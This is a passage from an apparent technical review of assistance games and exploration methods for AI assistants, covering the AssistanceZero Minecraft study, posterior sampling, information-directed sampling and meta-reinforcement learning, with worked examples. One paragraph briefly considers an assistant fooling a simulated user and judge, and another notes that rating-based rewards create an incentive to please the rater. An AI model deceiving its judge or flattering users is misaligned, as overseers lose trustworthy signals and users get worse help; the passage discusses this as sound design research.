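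The last three models used piKL, which combines imitation with planning. It runs a tree search for the person, who can see the goal, and uses an imitation model as the policy π in the search formula. The constant c sets the balance between imitation and planning. With c at 10, the model built faster than real people, and with c at 50 it built more slowly. The researchers chose 30. The table gives the results for the models that learned from all 18 games, along with the two that only maximized reward. A lower prediction error means the model gave a higher probability to what people did when building alone.

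| | Prediction error | House built after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The imitation model predicts individual moves best, but its small errors accumulate and it falls far behind real builders. piKL predicts moves almost as well and builds at a realistic speed.

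The researchers then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all eight. The piKL models generally produced the best assistants and the reward-maximizing ones the worst, probably because an assistant needs a partner who is realistic in both respects. A near-perfect builder hardly ever misplaces a block, so an assistant trained with one may treat a real person's slip as proof of what they want. The assistant also gets little practice at helping, because the house is almost finished after five minutes. An imitation model misplaces too many blocks, so each block is weaker evidence about the house than a real person's would be.

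piKL plans as if the other player will do nothing, much like the human who works alone in the block game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac. Its person therefore has little reason to teach, except for any teaching that the imitation data happened to contain. In the block game, a robot with this assumption could end up building the wrong shape whatever the person did. Minecraft is more forgiving because the person can break a wrong block, and the assistant can learn from that.

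### Sixteen people and three assistants

For the human study, Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two other ways of training an assistant. The first resembles code completion. A network learned to predict a builder's moves without seeing the goal, and acted when it was confident about the next move. The second started from this network and trained it to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the recorded games. When paired with the piKL human model, these two assistants each saved only four or five of the 245 human actions. AssistanceZero saved about 65 and built 26% of the house.

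Sixteen people then built houses in Minecraft itself. Each person practiced on one house, then built it four more times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-trained assistant and with a human expert. The order varied, which helps separate the assistant's effect from that of practice. Participants did not know which assistant they had. According to the project's website, the human expert had not seen the houses beforehand either.

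Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than they did alone (p < 0.05 on a one-sided test). Only one person served as the expert, so the expert's score is only a rough guide to how well people can do this job.

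The low score for imitation is weak evidence against imitation in general, because that assistant had only nine games of expert help to copy, although the researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings. AssistanceZero had practiced for millions of steps with a simulated person. The result does show that a human model built from 18 recorded games can be enough to train a useful assistant, while copying the expert's moves from nine of those games was not.

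AssistanceZero was not compared with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings. More than half of an assistant's actions in this game are movements, and a rater would struggle to judge whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up.

### Does the assistant gather information?

The search could show that a question is worth asking. In the folder example, if the network predicts accurately, its goal prediction becomes certain after a simulated answer and stays the same after a simulated wait. The search therefore gives asking its true value of 9, and the assistant asks immediately.

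Those accurate predictions could be hard to learn, though, because the network learns what an answer means only from practice games in which the assistant asked a question. Random noise in the search makes the assistant sometimes try unusual actions, but until the goal predictions respond to answers, every question looks like a loss of 1. The policy could stop asking questions before the network has learned to use the answers, much as PPO stopped building.

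The Minecraft experiments cannot settle this because the game gives the assistant no way to ask a question. The closest substitute would be to place a block in order to learn from the person's reaction. If a block has a 40% chance of being right, placing it loses 0.2 on average, but the reaction might reveal what a whole wall should look like. Laidlaw and colleagues do not report the assistant doing this. In their examples, it digs out a foundation after the person has outlined it, continues a roof that the person has started, and removes extra blocks from a wall after the person breaks one. In each case it learns from something the person chose to do. The assistant might have built the wall too tall as a test, but it could just as well have done so by mistake.

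The assistant also has little reason to sacrifice reward for information in this game. The person builds all the time and so reveals the goal without being asked, which is also how Javdani defends the robot arm that never asks. Mistakes are easy to undo, as in the problems where Fern and colleagues proved that greedy help is nearly optimal. With a discount factor of 0.95, a correct block placed 60 steps from now counts for less than 5% of one placed immediately, so even a perfect planner would give up very little now to find out what a roof built much later should look like.

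The experiments show that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from a person's actions and help while it is still unsure, with far more possible goals than earlier methods could handle. They do not test whether AssistanceZero would accept a loss to learn more. They also do not compare it with an assistant that had the same goal predictions but placed any block that was more likely than not to be right. If that assistant helped as much, then planning for what the person might reveal contributed nothing.

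*MDC-R* (2025) describes 509 conversations from a similar building task, in which one person sees the target structure but cannot build, and another builds without seeing it. The builder can ask for clarification at any time, so an assistant in that role would have to decide whether to ask or guess. How much a wrong guess matters also depends on the task. *MindZero* (2026), which tests helpers in a simpler construction game, notes that a helper can incur large penalties if it commits to the wrong goal early and has to change course.

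### From Minecraft to code and conversation

Gensyn, a company that runs a network for training AI systems, built a public demonstration of the method. Its *Introducing BlockAssist* describes a Minecraft assistant that follows the AssistanceZero setup and retrains on recordings of its user's games. A second Gensyn program helped people solve programming exercises. According to *Introducing CodeAssist*, a small trainable model determined when and how the program helped, and a fixed language model wrote the code. The small model was trained on which lines the user kept, changed or deleted.

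CodeAssist did not ask questions either, and when the user paused, it typed directly into their file without confirmation. Gensyn's *Using CodeAssist* warns that immediately deleting everything the assistant writes can make a session useless for training. In the Minecraft study, by contrast, breaking one block was enough to correct the assistant within the same game. Gensyn no longer maintains either program.

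*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to coding help. Its assistant is designed to increase the user's ability to make the changes they want, and to leave important decisions to the user. In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted a larger share of them.

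Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how an assistance game could train a chatbot. The messages are the actions, and the hidden goal is a written description of a task. One language model plays a user with that task, and another reads the description and judges whether the assistant completed it. The assistant should have a reason to ask clarifying questions if one or two messages cannot convey the whole task. It would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user unless it also fooled the judge. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests that neither the assistant nor the user sees in full. This would reward the assistant for finding bugs the user has missed.

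Parts of this design now exist. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trains assistants in conversations with simulated users. A judge that has information the assistant lacks assesses whether the assistant met the user's underlying goal. The paper warns that an assistant trained with a role-playing language model may adapt to a narrow range of conversations and do poorly with real people. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also trains an assistant on simulated conversations, but the reward is the simulated user's own rating of each reply. This restores the incentive to please the rater, which assistance games are supposed to remove.

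Ma, Qu and colleagues write in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) that assistance games "have not yet been applied to modern LLM agents". Their system, GOOD, applies the idea without training. A language model keeps a list of possible goals in plain words, such as "vanilla cake for 12" or "no dairy", and adds or removes goals as the conversation goes on. The model compares sets of goals in pairs, and the program counts wins and losses to estimate how likely each set is. In tests on grocery shopping, household robotics and coding, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat systems that did not track goals, at a slightly higher cost per round. Language models scored most of these results.

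A separate test with 30 multiple-choice questions shows that the main difficulty is coming up with good candidates. When the correct answer was among 20 candidates, the pairwise comparisons found it every time, while asking the model directly succeeded only 56% to 63% of the time. When the model had to come up with the candidates itself, the pairwise method fell to 33%, slightly below a model that answered directly without listing any goals. GOOD can ask the user questions, and it shows the language model which goals are still uncertain. But the language model decides whether to ask a question based only on its prompt, without calculating how useful the answer would be.

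## Acting on one guessed goal, or paying a bonus for information

Tree search and AssistanceZero both simulate what the assistant might learn, which takes many simulations per decision or a long training run. Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, avoids this work. The assistant draws one goal at random from its belief, finds the best plan for that goal and carries it out. POMCP also draws goals, but only inside its simulations, where the choice of action can't depend on which goal was drawn.

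### One draw, one plan

The method takes little computation because each draw requires solving only one ordinary planning problem with a known goal, however many goals are possible. *Amortized Thompson Sampling and Efficient Information-Directed Sampling for Simulator-Based Design* (Kobiela and Gutmann, 2026) reduces this computation further by training a network in advance to give the best action for any draw.

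*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses an example to show why acting on a random draw can be sensible. An agent repeatedly chooses among three options that give a reward of either 1 or 0. It has tried the first two 1,000 times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five times, with two successes. An agent that always picks the option with the best average will stay with the first and never find out whether the third is better. One that sometimes experiments at random will waste as many trials on the second option as it uses to learn about the third. Posterior sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, which is 82% for the first, 18% for the third and almost zero for the second.

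In the folder example, the same rule does badly. The assistant draws the blue goal with probability 0.6 and fetches blue, which is worth 2 on average. Otherwise it draws the red goal and fetches red, which is worth −2. Its average reward is

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−2) = 0.4

Always fetching blue would earn 2. The assistant never asks, because it plans as if it already knew the goal, so the answer would be no use to it. Unlike QMDP, it also never waits.

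If the user can hand back a wrong folder for a loss of 2, posterior sampling earns 9.04, slightly more than the 9 from asking first. So in this example, the method does serious harm only when the first mistake can't be undone.

### An option that is never the best

Russo and colleagues describe a problem in which posterior sampling learns slowly even though mistakes are reversible. One of ten numbered options is correct and gives a reward of 1 every time the agent picks it. The other nine give nothing. An eleventh option gives a reward of 1/(2n), where n is the number of the correct option, so a reward of 0.5 means that option 1 is correct and a reward of 0.05 means that option 10 is.

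The reward for this revealing action is never more than 0.5, so it is not the best choice for any value of n, and posterior sampling never picks it. The agent tries the ten options one at a time. It is equally likely to make any number of wrong guesses from zero to nine, so it loses 4.5 on average compared with an agent that knows the answer. Taking the revealing action once gives an average reward of about 0.15, a loss of about 0.85, and every later choice is correct. With 1,000 options, posterior sampling loses 499.5 on average, while taking the revealing action first loses just under 1.

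Posterior sampling explores only through actions that are best under some possible goal. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has to deliver a package in an unfamiliar building. Posterior sampling would send it to one office after another but never to the building directory, because a robot that knew the right office would have no reason to go there. For the same reason, an agent using posterior sampling would never ask a question if asking had any drawback, such as a delay.

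How long the agent keeps each draw also matters. Russo and colleagues describe an agent that starts in the middle of a row of positions and doesn't know which end holds the reward. If it draws one possibility and keeps it for the whole attempt, it walks straight to an end and learns the answer. If it draws again at every step, it wanders back and forth, and with ten steps to either end and only ten steps per attempt, it reaches an end about once in 512 attempts. But an assistant that keeps its draw for a whole task will ignore the user's corrections until the next task.

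### Guarantees for repeated attempts

Despite these failures, posterior sampling has strong theoretical guarantees. In September 2026, Goo and Hong, in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, settled a long-standing question about how good they are. Their agent faces the same unknown MDP for K episodes of L steps each, with S states, A actions and a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. Before each episode, it draws a complete MDP from its belief and follows the best plan for it. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, its total expected regret is at most

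√(S A L³ K) + S² A L²

The average regret per episode therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√K. This rate is "minimax-optimal", meaning that no algorithm can guarantee a better one on the hardest problems. Earlier proofs gave weaker rates or required restrictions on the initial belief, such as treating different parts of the MDP as independent. Goo and Hong's result holds for any initial belief that correctly describes how likely each MDP is.

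The proof starts from the fact that the true MDP and the drawn one have the same probability distribution, given what the agent has seen. The agent's estimate of how much the best plan would earn is therefore right on average, so its expected regret equals the expected difference between what its plan would earn in the drawn MDP and what it earns in the true one. That difference can be large only if the plan leads through parts of the MDP that the agent doesn't yet understand, and going there gives it data to correct its belief.

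This is consistent with the failures above. A minimax guarantee concerns the hardest problems, which may have no revealing action. It also allows early losses if their average over many episodes is small. In the ten-option problem, a loss of 4.5 is only 0.0045 per round over 1,000 rounds. But the guarantee is uninformative for a single episode, because the bound is larger than L, the most an agent can lose in one episode. With ten states, five actions and ten steps per episode, even the first term of the bound is uninformative for about the first 500 episodes.

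The theorem also assumes that the agent sees its rewards, but an assistant may never find out whether it fetched the right folder. If the user wants the same color every day but never reacts, posterior sampling will keep fetching red on 40% of days and earn 0.4 on average each time.

Irreversible mistakes are a problem for learning guarantees in general. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent facing an untried action that could lead to paradise or disaster, so trying it and ignoring it are both risky. Some definitions of success avoid this problem by judging the agent only on what it does after its past errors. An agent that is already in the disaster then counts as successful, because nothing it does could improve matters. According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the most common remedy is to let the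 agent ask for help, but the agent must then decide when to ask.

### Cars that probe other drivers

One way to make an assistant ask is to reward it directly for reducing its uncertainty. The reward is usually based on the entropy of the belief,

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ), summed over goals

which is 0 when the assistant is certain and 1 bit when two goals are equally likely. The expected information gain of an action is the average drop in entropy that it will cause:

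EIG(a) = H(b) − E[ H(b′) ]

In the folder example, the initial entropy is 0.97 bits. A truthful answer removes all of it, so asking has an expected information gain of 0.97 bits, while waiting has a gain of zero. For the mumbling user, whom the assistant hears correctly 80% of the time, the expected gain from asking is 0.27 bits.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, used this measure for a self-driving car that shares the road with a human driver. The hidden quantity φ is the driver's state, either attentive or distracted, and the car's reward at each step is

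H(b_t) − H(b_(t+1)) + λ r_goal

The first two terms together are the information gained during the step. The last term is the car's ordinary reward, which here mainly discourages collisions. A higher λ makes the car probe less. The researchers chose λ by experiment.

To predict what it will learn, the car needs a model of how each kind of driver reacts. Sadigh and colleagues learned a reward function from people's driving in a simulator, then reduced the weight on avoiding collisions to represent a distracted driver. The car assumes that the driver knows its next few moves and responds to maximize the driver's own reward. It then searches for the moves that would make attentive and distracted drivers react most differently. Afterward, it updates its belief by treating reactions with lower reward as exponentially less likely.

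The car found three ways to test a driver's attention, though it had no instructions to do so. On a highway it edged into the driver's lane, or braked slightly if the driver was behind it. At an intersection it inched forward. An attentive driver would react to each move, but a distracted one might not.

Eight people drove in a simulator with this car and with one that only updated its belief from what it happened to see, paying attention to the road in some trials and playing a phone game in others. The probing car's belief was significantly more accurate whether people were attentive or distracted (p < 0.0001, from repeated measurements of the same few people). Averaged over both cars, the estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The cars could therefore tell the two apart, but because the averages combine both cars,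 they don't measure how much probing helped.

The probing car also moved back into its lane, braked less, or reversed when the driver seemed distracted, because its reward still included safety. Sadigh and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the car's belief. They did not test whether probing helped the car complete a task, or whether people would accept a car that tests them. They suggest that a robot arm could use the same method by moving toward one item to see whether the person objects. Researchers still use information gain this way; *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) applies it to lane changes.

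### How much is a bit worth?

A bonus can pay for answers that will not change any decision. Suppose the assistant in the folder example also doesn't know which of 16 equally likely colors the user would choose for a house. The assistant could ask about this as well, for the same price of 1. The answer would provide 4 bits of information about what the user wants, but none about the folders. Let the assistant choose the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and a bonus of w per bit:

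| Bonus per bit | What the assistant does | Reward, without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.75 | Fetches blue | 2 |
| 0.75 to 3.09 | Asks about the house, then fetches blue | 1 |
| Above 3.09 | Asks about the house, then the folder, then fetches the right one | 8 |

No value of w produces the best behavior, which is to ask only about the folder and earn 9. The designer can tune w to avoid the worst result, but the right setting depends on the other rewards. If the gain from a right folder and the loss from a wrong one were both ten times as large, the assistant would ask about the folder only when w was above about 21.6.

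Russo and Van Roy (2017), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, describe an online shop with the same problem. The shop can display any number of products, so it should always show all of them and let the customer pick a favorite. But if it gets a large enough bonus for learning the customer's tastes, it will start hiding the favorite to discover the second choice. Javdani instead proposes reducing uncertainty only until there is enough information to make a decision.

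Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, compared a bonus like Sadigh's with planning over beliefs. Their planner builds a small tree of possible human reactions and updates the belief along each branch, so it probes a driver only if the information is likely to improve its later driving. To limit the computation, it counts the benefits of learning only for the first few steps. Hu and Fisac tested each version of each planner in 100 trials with simulated drivers.

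The bonus reduced collisions, but even with a carefully tuned weight, the planner consistently performed worse overall than one that planned over beliefs. In one trial, the planner with the bonus effectively reduced its uncertainty early on but missed a more efficient way to overtake. The bonus did not save time either, since both planners took about 0.48 seconds per decision with one other driver. With three people nearby, both took about four seconds, far too slow for a simulation that advances in steps of 0.2 seconds.

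### Regret per bit

Information-directed sampling (IDS), which Russo and Van Roy introduced, replaces the weighted bonus with a ratio. It chooses actions to minimize

Ψ = (expected immediate regret)² / information gain

The information gain in this formula includes only information about which action is best. A question about the color of the house adds nothing to it, and the shop has no reason to hide the customer's favorite. In the ten-option problem, a guess has an expected regret of 0.9 and gains 0.47 bits, for a ratio of 1.73. The revealing action has a regret of 0.85 and gains 3.32 bits, for a ratio of 0.22, so IDS picks it first.

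The ratio also leads to a guarantee. If Ψ never exceeds some number Γ, the squared regret in each round is at most Γ times the information gained in that round. The total information gained cannot exceed the agent's initial uncertainty about the best action, H₀. Over K rounds, the expected regret is therefore at most

√(Γ H₀ K)

IDS may choose randomly between two actions if the mixture has a lower ratio than either action alone. In the folder example, suppose regret is measured against an assistant that knows the goal, and the goal is assumed to be known after the current step. The regret is then 8 for fetching blue, 1 for asking and 0.1 for waiting. Asking has a ratio of 1.03, but asking with probability 1/9 and otherwise waiting has a ratio of 0.37. The assistant therefore waits eight steps on average before it asks, and earns 8.2. This is far better than posterior sampling but worse than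 asking immediately, as a version of IDS limited to single actions would do.

IDS can value an answer that is useful only in combination with later ones. Russo and Van Roy contrast it with the knowledge gradient, a method that values an observation by how much it improves the next decision. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 half the time. There is a 20% chance that a second option gives the same reward three-quarters of the time, and an 80% chance that it does so only one-quarter of the time. A single success raises the second option's expected reward only to 0.46, still below the first option's 0.5, so it cannot change the agent's choice. The knowledge gradient therefore never tries the second option, no matter how many rounds remain, while IDS sometimes does.

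Kobiela and Gutmann compared these rules on a simulated laboratory problem. The task was to choose how strongly to activate a gene in bacteria so that they would produce as much of a fluorescent protein as possible. Each method chose three experiments, after which every method made the final choice by highest expected reward. The averages over 1,000 runs were:

| How the first three actions were chosen | Regret of final choice | Total regret |
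|---|---|---|
| Highest expected reward | 0.111 | 0.97 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.027 | 1.31 |
| Highest information gain about the best action | 0.009 | 6.62 |
| Best expected next decision | 0.007 | 6.09 |
| IDS | 0.013 | 0.89 |

Choosing the highest expected reward each time led to the worst final choice, because the agent learned too little. The two methods that ignored immediate reward made the best final choices, but they gave up a lot of reward while experimenting. They would suit a designer who cares only about the final product. IDS had the lowest total regret, which matters more for an assistant whose questions and mistakes all affect the user. In a second problem, designing a genetic oscillator, IDS again had the lowest total regret, but the final choices differed little between methods.

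Calculating the ratio requires estimates of regret and information gain, which are hard to get for open-ended tasks. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) uses language models to carry out the separate steps of posterior sampling. One model writes a plausible description of the unknown environment, another acts as if that description were true, and a third updates a written summary of what the agent has learned.

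*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* also describes a version of IDS in which language models score each action for regret and information gain, and a preliminary test of it on a game of guessing a hidden number code. The IDS agent first tested all the unknown digits and then worked out their order, which was closer to the best strategy than the posterior sampling agent's approach. Posterior sampling had trouble once it had found some correct digits, because every guess had to be a code that was possible under its beliefs.

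## Assistants trained by reinforcement learning across many users

Posterior sampling and information-directed sampling both need a belief about the goal and a rule for acting on it. Reinforcement learning can produce an assistant without the designer supplying either. The designer simulates many users with different goals, gives the assistant a memory, and adjusts its neural network to increase the total reward it earns with each user. If asking about the folder earns more reward than guessing, training should teach the assistant to ask, but it can still produce an assistant that guesses.

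The approach is called memory-based meta-reinforcement learning, because the agent learns how to learn about each new problem. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Each trial draws a new problem at random and gives the network several attempts at it. At every step, the network receives the current state, its last action, the reward, and a signal that marks the end of an attempt. The network keeps its memory between attempts and resets it for each new problem.

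A standard reinforcement learning algorithm slowly changes the network's weights to increase the total reward over a trial. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new problem only through its memory. Hoppmann and Scholz point out that the objective has no separate term for exploration. The agent has to explore early because that raises its reward in later attempts.

For an assistant, each problem is a user with a hidden goal. The designer can still use the reward to adjust the weights but has to leave it out of the network's input, because real users do not supply rewards.

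### Why the best trained policy is Bayes-optimal

Training tries to maximize the average reward over goals drawn from a distribution p(θ):

J(π) = Σ p(θ) E[ total reward | θ, π ], summed over goals

The policy π chooses each action based on the history h of the assistant's actions and observations. Because θ is not an input to π, the training games that reach a given history contain goals in the proportions that Bayes' rule would give, as in POMCP's search tree. The average reward that follows an action in those games is therefore its expected reward under the belief, including the benefit of better choices later. A policy that maximizes J must pick the best action after every history it can reach, as the Bellman equation over beliefs requires.

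In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues credit this argument to earlier work by Pedro Ortega and colleagues. The argument requires that the network can represent the best policy and that training finds it.

Mikulik and colleagues tested the argument on 14 small problems with known best solutions. Ten involved predicting observations, such as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The other four involved choosing repeatedly between two options with unknown average rewards. After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like Bayes-optimal agents, and their memories contained nearly the same information as those agents' memories. For example, a Bayes-optimal predictor of coin tosses only has to count heads and tails, and the researchers could translate the network's memory into such counts with almost no change in the predictions.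 Translating the counts back worked less well, probably because the network also stored irrelevant details, such as the order of the tosses.

Networks given only the last few steps did much worse. With the mumbling user, for example, an assistant that remembers only the latest answer cannot detect when one color is two answers ahead, so it can earn only about 5 instead of 5.9.

In these tests, every choice that gave information could also earn a reward, so the tests don't show whether training will find an action that only gives information, such as asking a question.

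The second condition can fail even without such actions. With five options and ten choices, RL² earned 6.7 on average, compared with 5.7 for posterior sampling and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a method close to Bayes-optimal for these problems. With 50 options and 500 choices, RL² earned 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, and it matched that method's performance. The network could represent a better policy, but reinforcement learning had not found it. (The Gittins index does not know the hidden rewards, so imitating it is safer than imitating a privileged expert that does.)

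### A separate network for the belief

RL² uses the same reward to learn both how to infer the current problem and how to act. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) divides these tasks among three networks. An encoder turns the history so far into a probability distribution over m, a short list of numbers that describes the current problem. A decoder uses m to predict the states and rewards of the whole trial, including future steps. The policy receives the current state and the distribution over m, so its actions can depend on how much uncertainty remains about the problem.

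Training maximizes

L = E[ J + λ Σ ELBO_t ], summed over time steps t

where J is the policy's reward, λ is a weight, and

ELBO_t = E[ log p(τ | m) ] − KL( q(m | h_t) ‖ q(m | h_(t−1)) )

Here τ is the full sequence of states and rewards, and q is the encoder's distribution. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalizes changes in the belief from one step to the next, so the encoder changes it only when new evidence improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. VariBAD needs only the observed states and rewards from each training game, not the true goal, which AssistanceZero requires.

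Zintgraf and colleagues compared strategies for finding a goal hidden in one of several cells of a grid. Each agent had six attempts of 15 steps. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells systematically and, from the second attempt, does as well as an agent that knows the goal from the start. Posterior sampling often crossed cells it had already searched and needed all six attempts to reach the same level. VariBAD reached it by the third.

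In practice, Zintgraf and colleagues do not train the encoder to increase the policy's reward, so the belief can improve even when the policy performs badly. But the encoder still learns only from the games the policy plays, so if an assistant never asks questions, its encoder cannot learn what the answers mean.

### A partner who knows which fruit to collect

Woodward, Finn and Hausman applied memory-based training to assistance. They trained two networks together, one as the assistant and the other as a stand-in for the user. Only the stand-in is given the goal, and both receive the same reward. This is an assistance game in which the designer does not write a model of the human, because the stand-in also learns how to behave.

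The first version of this work, *Training an Interactive Helper* (2019), used a row of five cells, with objects of two kinds appearing at the ends. Collecting the right kind earned 1, collecting the wrong kind lost 1, and each move by the partner lost 0.1. If the first object was the right kind, the partner collected it. Otherwise the partner stood still, and the assistant inferred that it should collect the other kind. The pair earned an average of 9.29 out of a possible 10, compared with 5.99 for a partner trained to work alone.

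Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, extended this to four experiments, mostly on a five-by-five grid with ten objects of two kinds. The players had ten steps to collect as many of the right kind as they could, again gaining or losing 1 per object. They could communicate only by moving or standing still. The assistant's memory started empty in each game, and it never saw the reward while playing. The average rewards were:

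| | Pair | Due to partner | Due to assistant | Partner alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: both see the whole grid | 4.6 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 1B: partner loses 0.4 per move | 3.6 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 2: each sees only nearby cells | 4.7 | 2.8 | 1.9 | – |
| 3: assistant may have to ask | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 | – |
| 4: real people as partners | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 3.8 |

In the first experiment, the assistant watched what the partner collected, then collected the same kind. When the partner was heavily penalized for moving, the assistant did nearly all the work. Showing the assistant the goal would have raised the pair's reward only to 4.9 in the first version and 4.0 in the second.

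Woodward and colleagues also trained an assistant without a memory. In the first version, it moved 80% of the time but never collected an object, and the pair earned 4.1, statistically the same as the partner alone. An assistant that can't remember what its partner collected has little basis for choosing. In the second version, it contributed 1.3, perhaps because the partner's current position was a sufficient signal in some games. The assistant with memory contributed 3.2.

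The second experiment let each player see only one cell in every direction and put all the objects around the edge of the grid, so an assistant that went off on its own would lose sight of its partner. The trained assistant moved with its partner until it saw an action that revealed the goal, and only then left to collect objects. This used up some of the assistant's ten steps, so it was an information-gathering action, though the assistant lost little by it. The behavior was also partly a convention between the two networks. In each training run, the pair tended to start in a fixed direction, but the direction differed between runs, so a person would not know which way to go.

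### How the assistant learned to ask

The third experiment produced behavior closer to asking a question. It used a small L-shaped grid with a single object, and each move by the partner carried a penalty of 0.1. In half the games, the assistant could see which kind of object to collect. The partner did not know whether the assistant had this information, so volunteering it would often waste a move.

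When the assistant did not know the goal, it moved into the partner's field of view. The partner then moved until it could see the object, and took one more step toward it only if the assistant should collect it. Woodward and colleagues describe the assistant's move as a question and the partner's response as an answer, though nobody had programmed either behavior.

The question was worth asking. If the object is equally likely to be right or wrong, collecting it without knowing earns 0 on average, while collecting it only when it is right earns 0.5. The partner's moves reduced the reward by an average of 0.1 per game, so if the partner moved only in the half of the games where the assistant asked, each answer reduced the reward by about 0.2, much less than the 0.5 it added.

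Showing the assistant the goal in half the games may also have made the question easier to learn. In those games, the assistant could practice collecting the right kind of object without asking first. It then only had to learn that a step by the partner carried the same information. The assistant saw all eight possible games in training, however, so the experiment doesn't show that the behavior carries over to new situations.

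### Playing with people

In the fourth experiment, the players collected lemons or plums and saw the grid as an image. Training was unstable. With the original method, 75% of runs failed, and 64% still failed with a new method that trained the two players with a shared estimate of future reward. Woodward and colleagues then paired ten trained assistants with ten people unfamiliar with the research. Each person played 20 games with the assistant and 20 alone, in random order.

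People earned 4.2 with the assistant and 3.8 alone, a significant improvement. The assistant and its training partner earned 4.6 together. Woodward and colleagues traced the gap between these teams and those with people to the 12% of games in which the assistant collected only the wrong fruit. Without those games, people and assistants earned 4.7, about the same as the trained pairs.

This comparison slightly favors the people, because it removes their failed games but keeps any failures of the trained pairs. The excluded games also show how harmful a wrong inference is, since the published averages imply that teams earned only about 0.5 in them, far less than the people earned alone. The assistant had learned to interpret one artificial partner, and some people moved differently from it. The assistant had no reason in this experiment to learn to ask the kind of question that emerged in the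 third experiment, so the results do not show whether people would understand such a question.

### Why training can miss a good question

Suppose training has only just begun on the folder task, and the assistant fetches the right folder with probability q after hearing a truthful answer. Asking first is then worth

−1 + 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 11

Fetching blue at once is worth 2, so asking is better only when q is above 0.65. An untrained assistant ignores the answer, so q is about 0.5 and asking is worth −1. Training therefore makes it ask less often. The assistant can learn to use answers only from games in which it asks, so it gets less and less practice. It may settle on always fetching blue, which is worth 2, even though asking and using the answer would be worth 9.

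Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because an agent can't learn to explore until it can use what it finds, and can't learn to use information until it explores. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, identify two conditions that together make the problem worst: exploring lowers the immediate reward, and it raises later reward only if the agent reliably uses the information. Both conditions hold for the question about the folders. The agent trained with PPO stopped building in Minecraft for a similar reason.

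Norman and Clune demonstrated the effect with a task that involved choosing among several options 100 times. One option always gave a reward of 0.5. The others gave 0 on average, but some gave more than 0.5, so the best strategy was to try them and then keep choosing the best one. In four of five training runs, RL² learned to choose only the guaranteed option, for a total reward of exactly 50. Its average over all five runs was 56.1, compared with 123.3 for posterior sampling. When Norman and Clune reduced the guaranteed reward to 0, RL² explored and did well. Evidently it could learn to explore, but usually didn't when exploring reduced its reward at first.

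The same thing happened in a maze with three possible reward locations, each of which gave +1 with probability 0.3 and −1 otherwise. A good agent would try locations until it found a positive one and return to it in later attempts. In all five training runs, RL² and VariBAD learned to spin on the spot and earn nothing. VariBAD's separate belief did not help because the agent never visited the locations and so learned nothing about their rewards.

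### Training the question and the answer separately

DREAM, the method of Liu and colleagues, first teaches the agent to use information it has not yet learned to find. Each training problem has a label, such as the user's identity. An encoder turns the label into a short description z, and one policy learns to solve the problem given z. A penalty on the amount of information in z removes whatever does not help that policy.

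A second policy then learns to explore. Its reward at each step is the improvement in a prediction of z from the history:

r_t = log q(z | h_(t+1)) − log q(z | h_t) − c

where c is a small penalty for each step. In the folder example, the first policy learns to fetch the right color while z still comes from the label. The second is then rewarded for asking about the color, even if no assistant has yet used an answer successfully. After training, the history replaces the label as the source of z.

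Unlike an ordinary information bonus, this reward does not encourage the assistant to ask about the color of the house, because z includes only what helps with the folders.

Liu and colleagues proved that, in a simple family of problems, DREAM needs fewer training samples than RL² by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. They also tested DREAM in a grid with four possible destinations, colored buses whose routes changed from problem to problem, and a map of those routes. DREAM learned to visit the map first and then take the right bus. A version of RL² and another method that trained everything together never learned to use the map, and did no better than an agent that did not explore. Posterior sampling would ignore the map, as it would a building directory.

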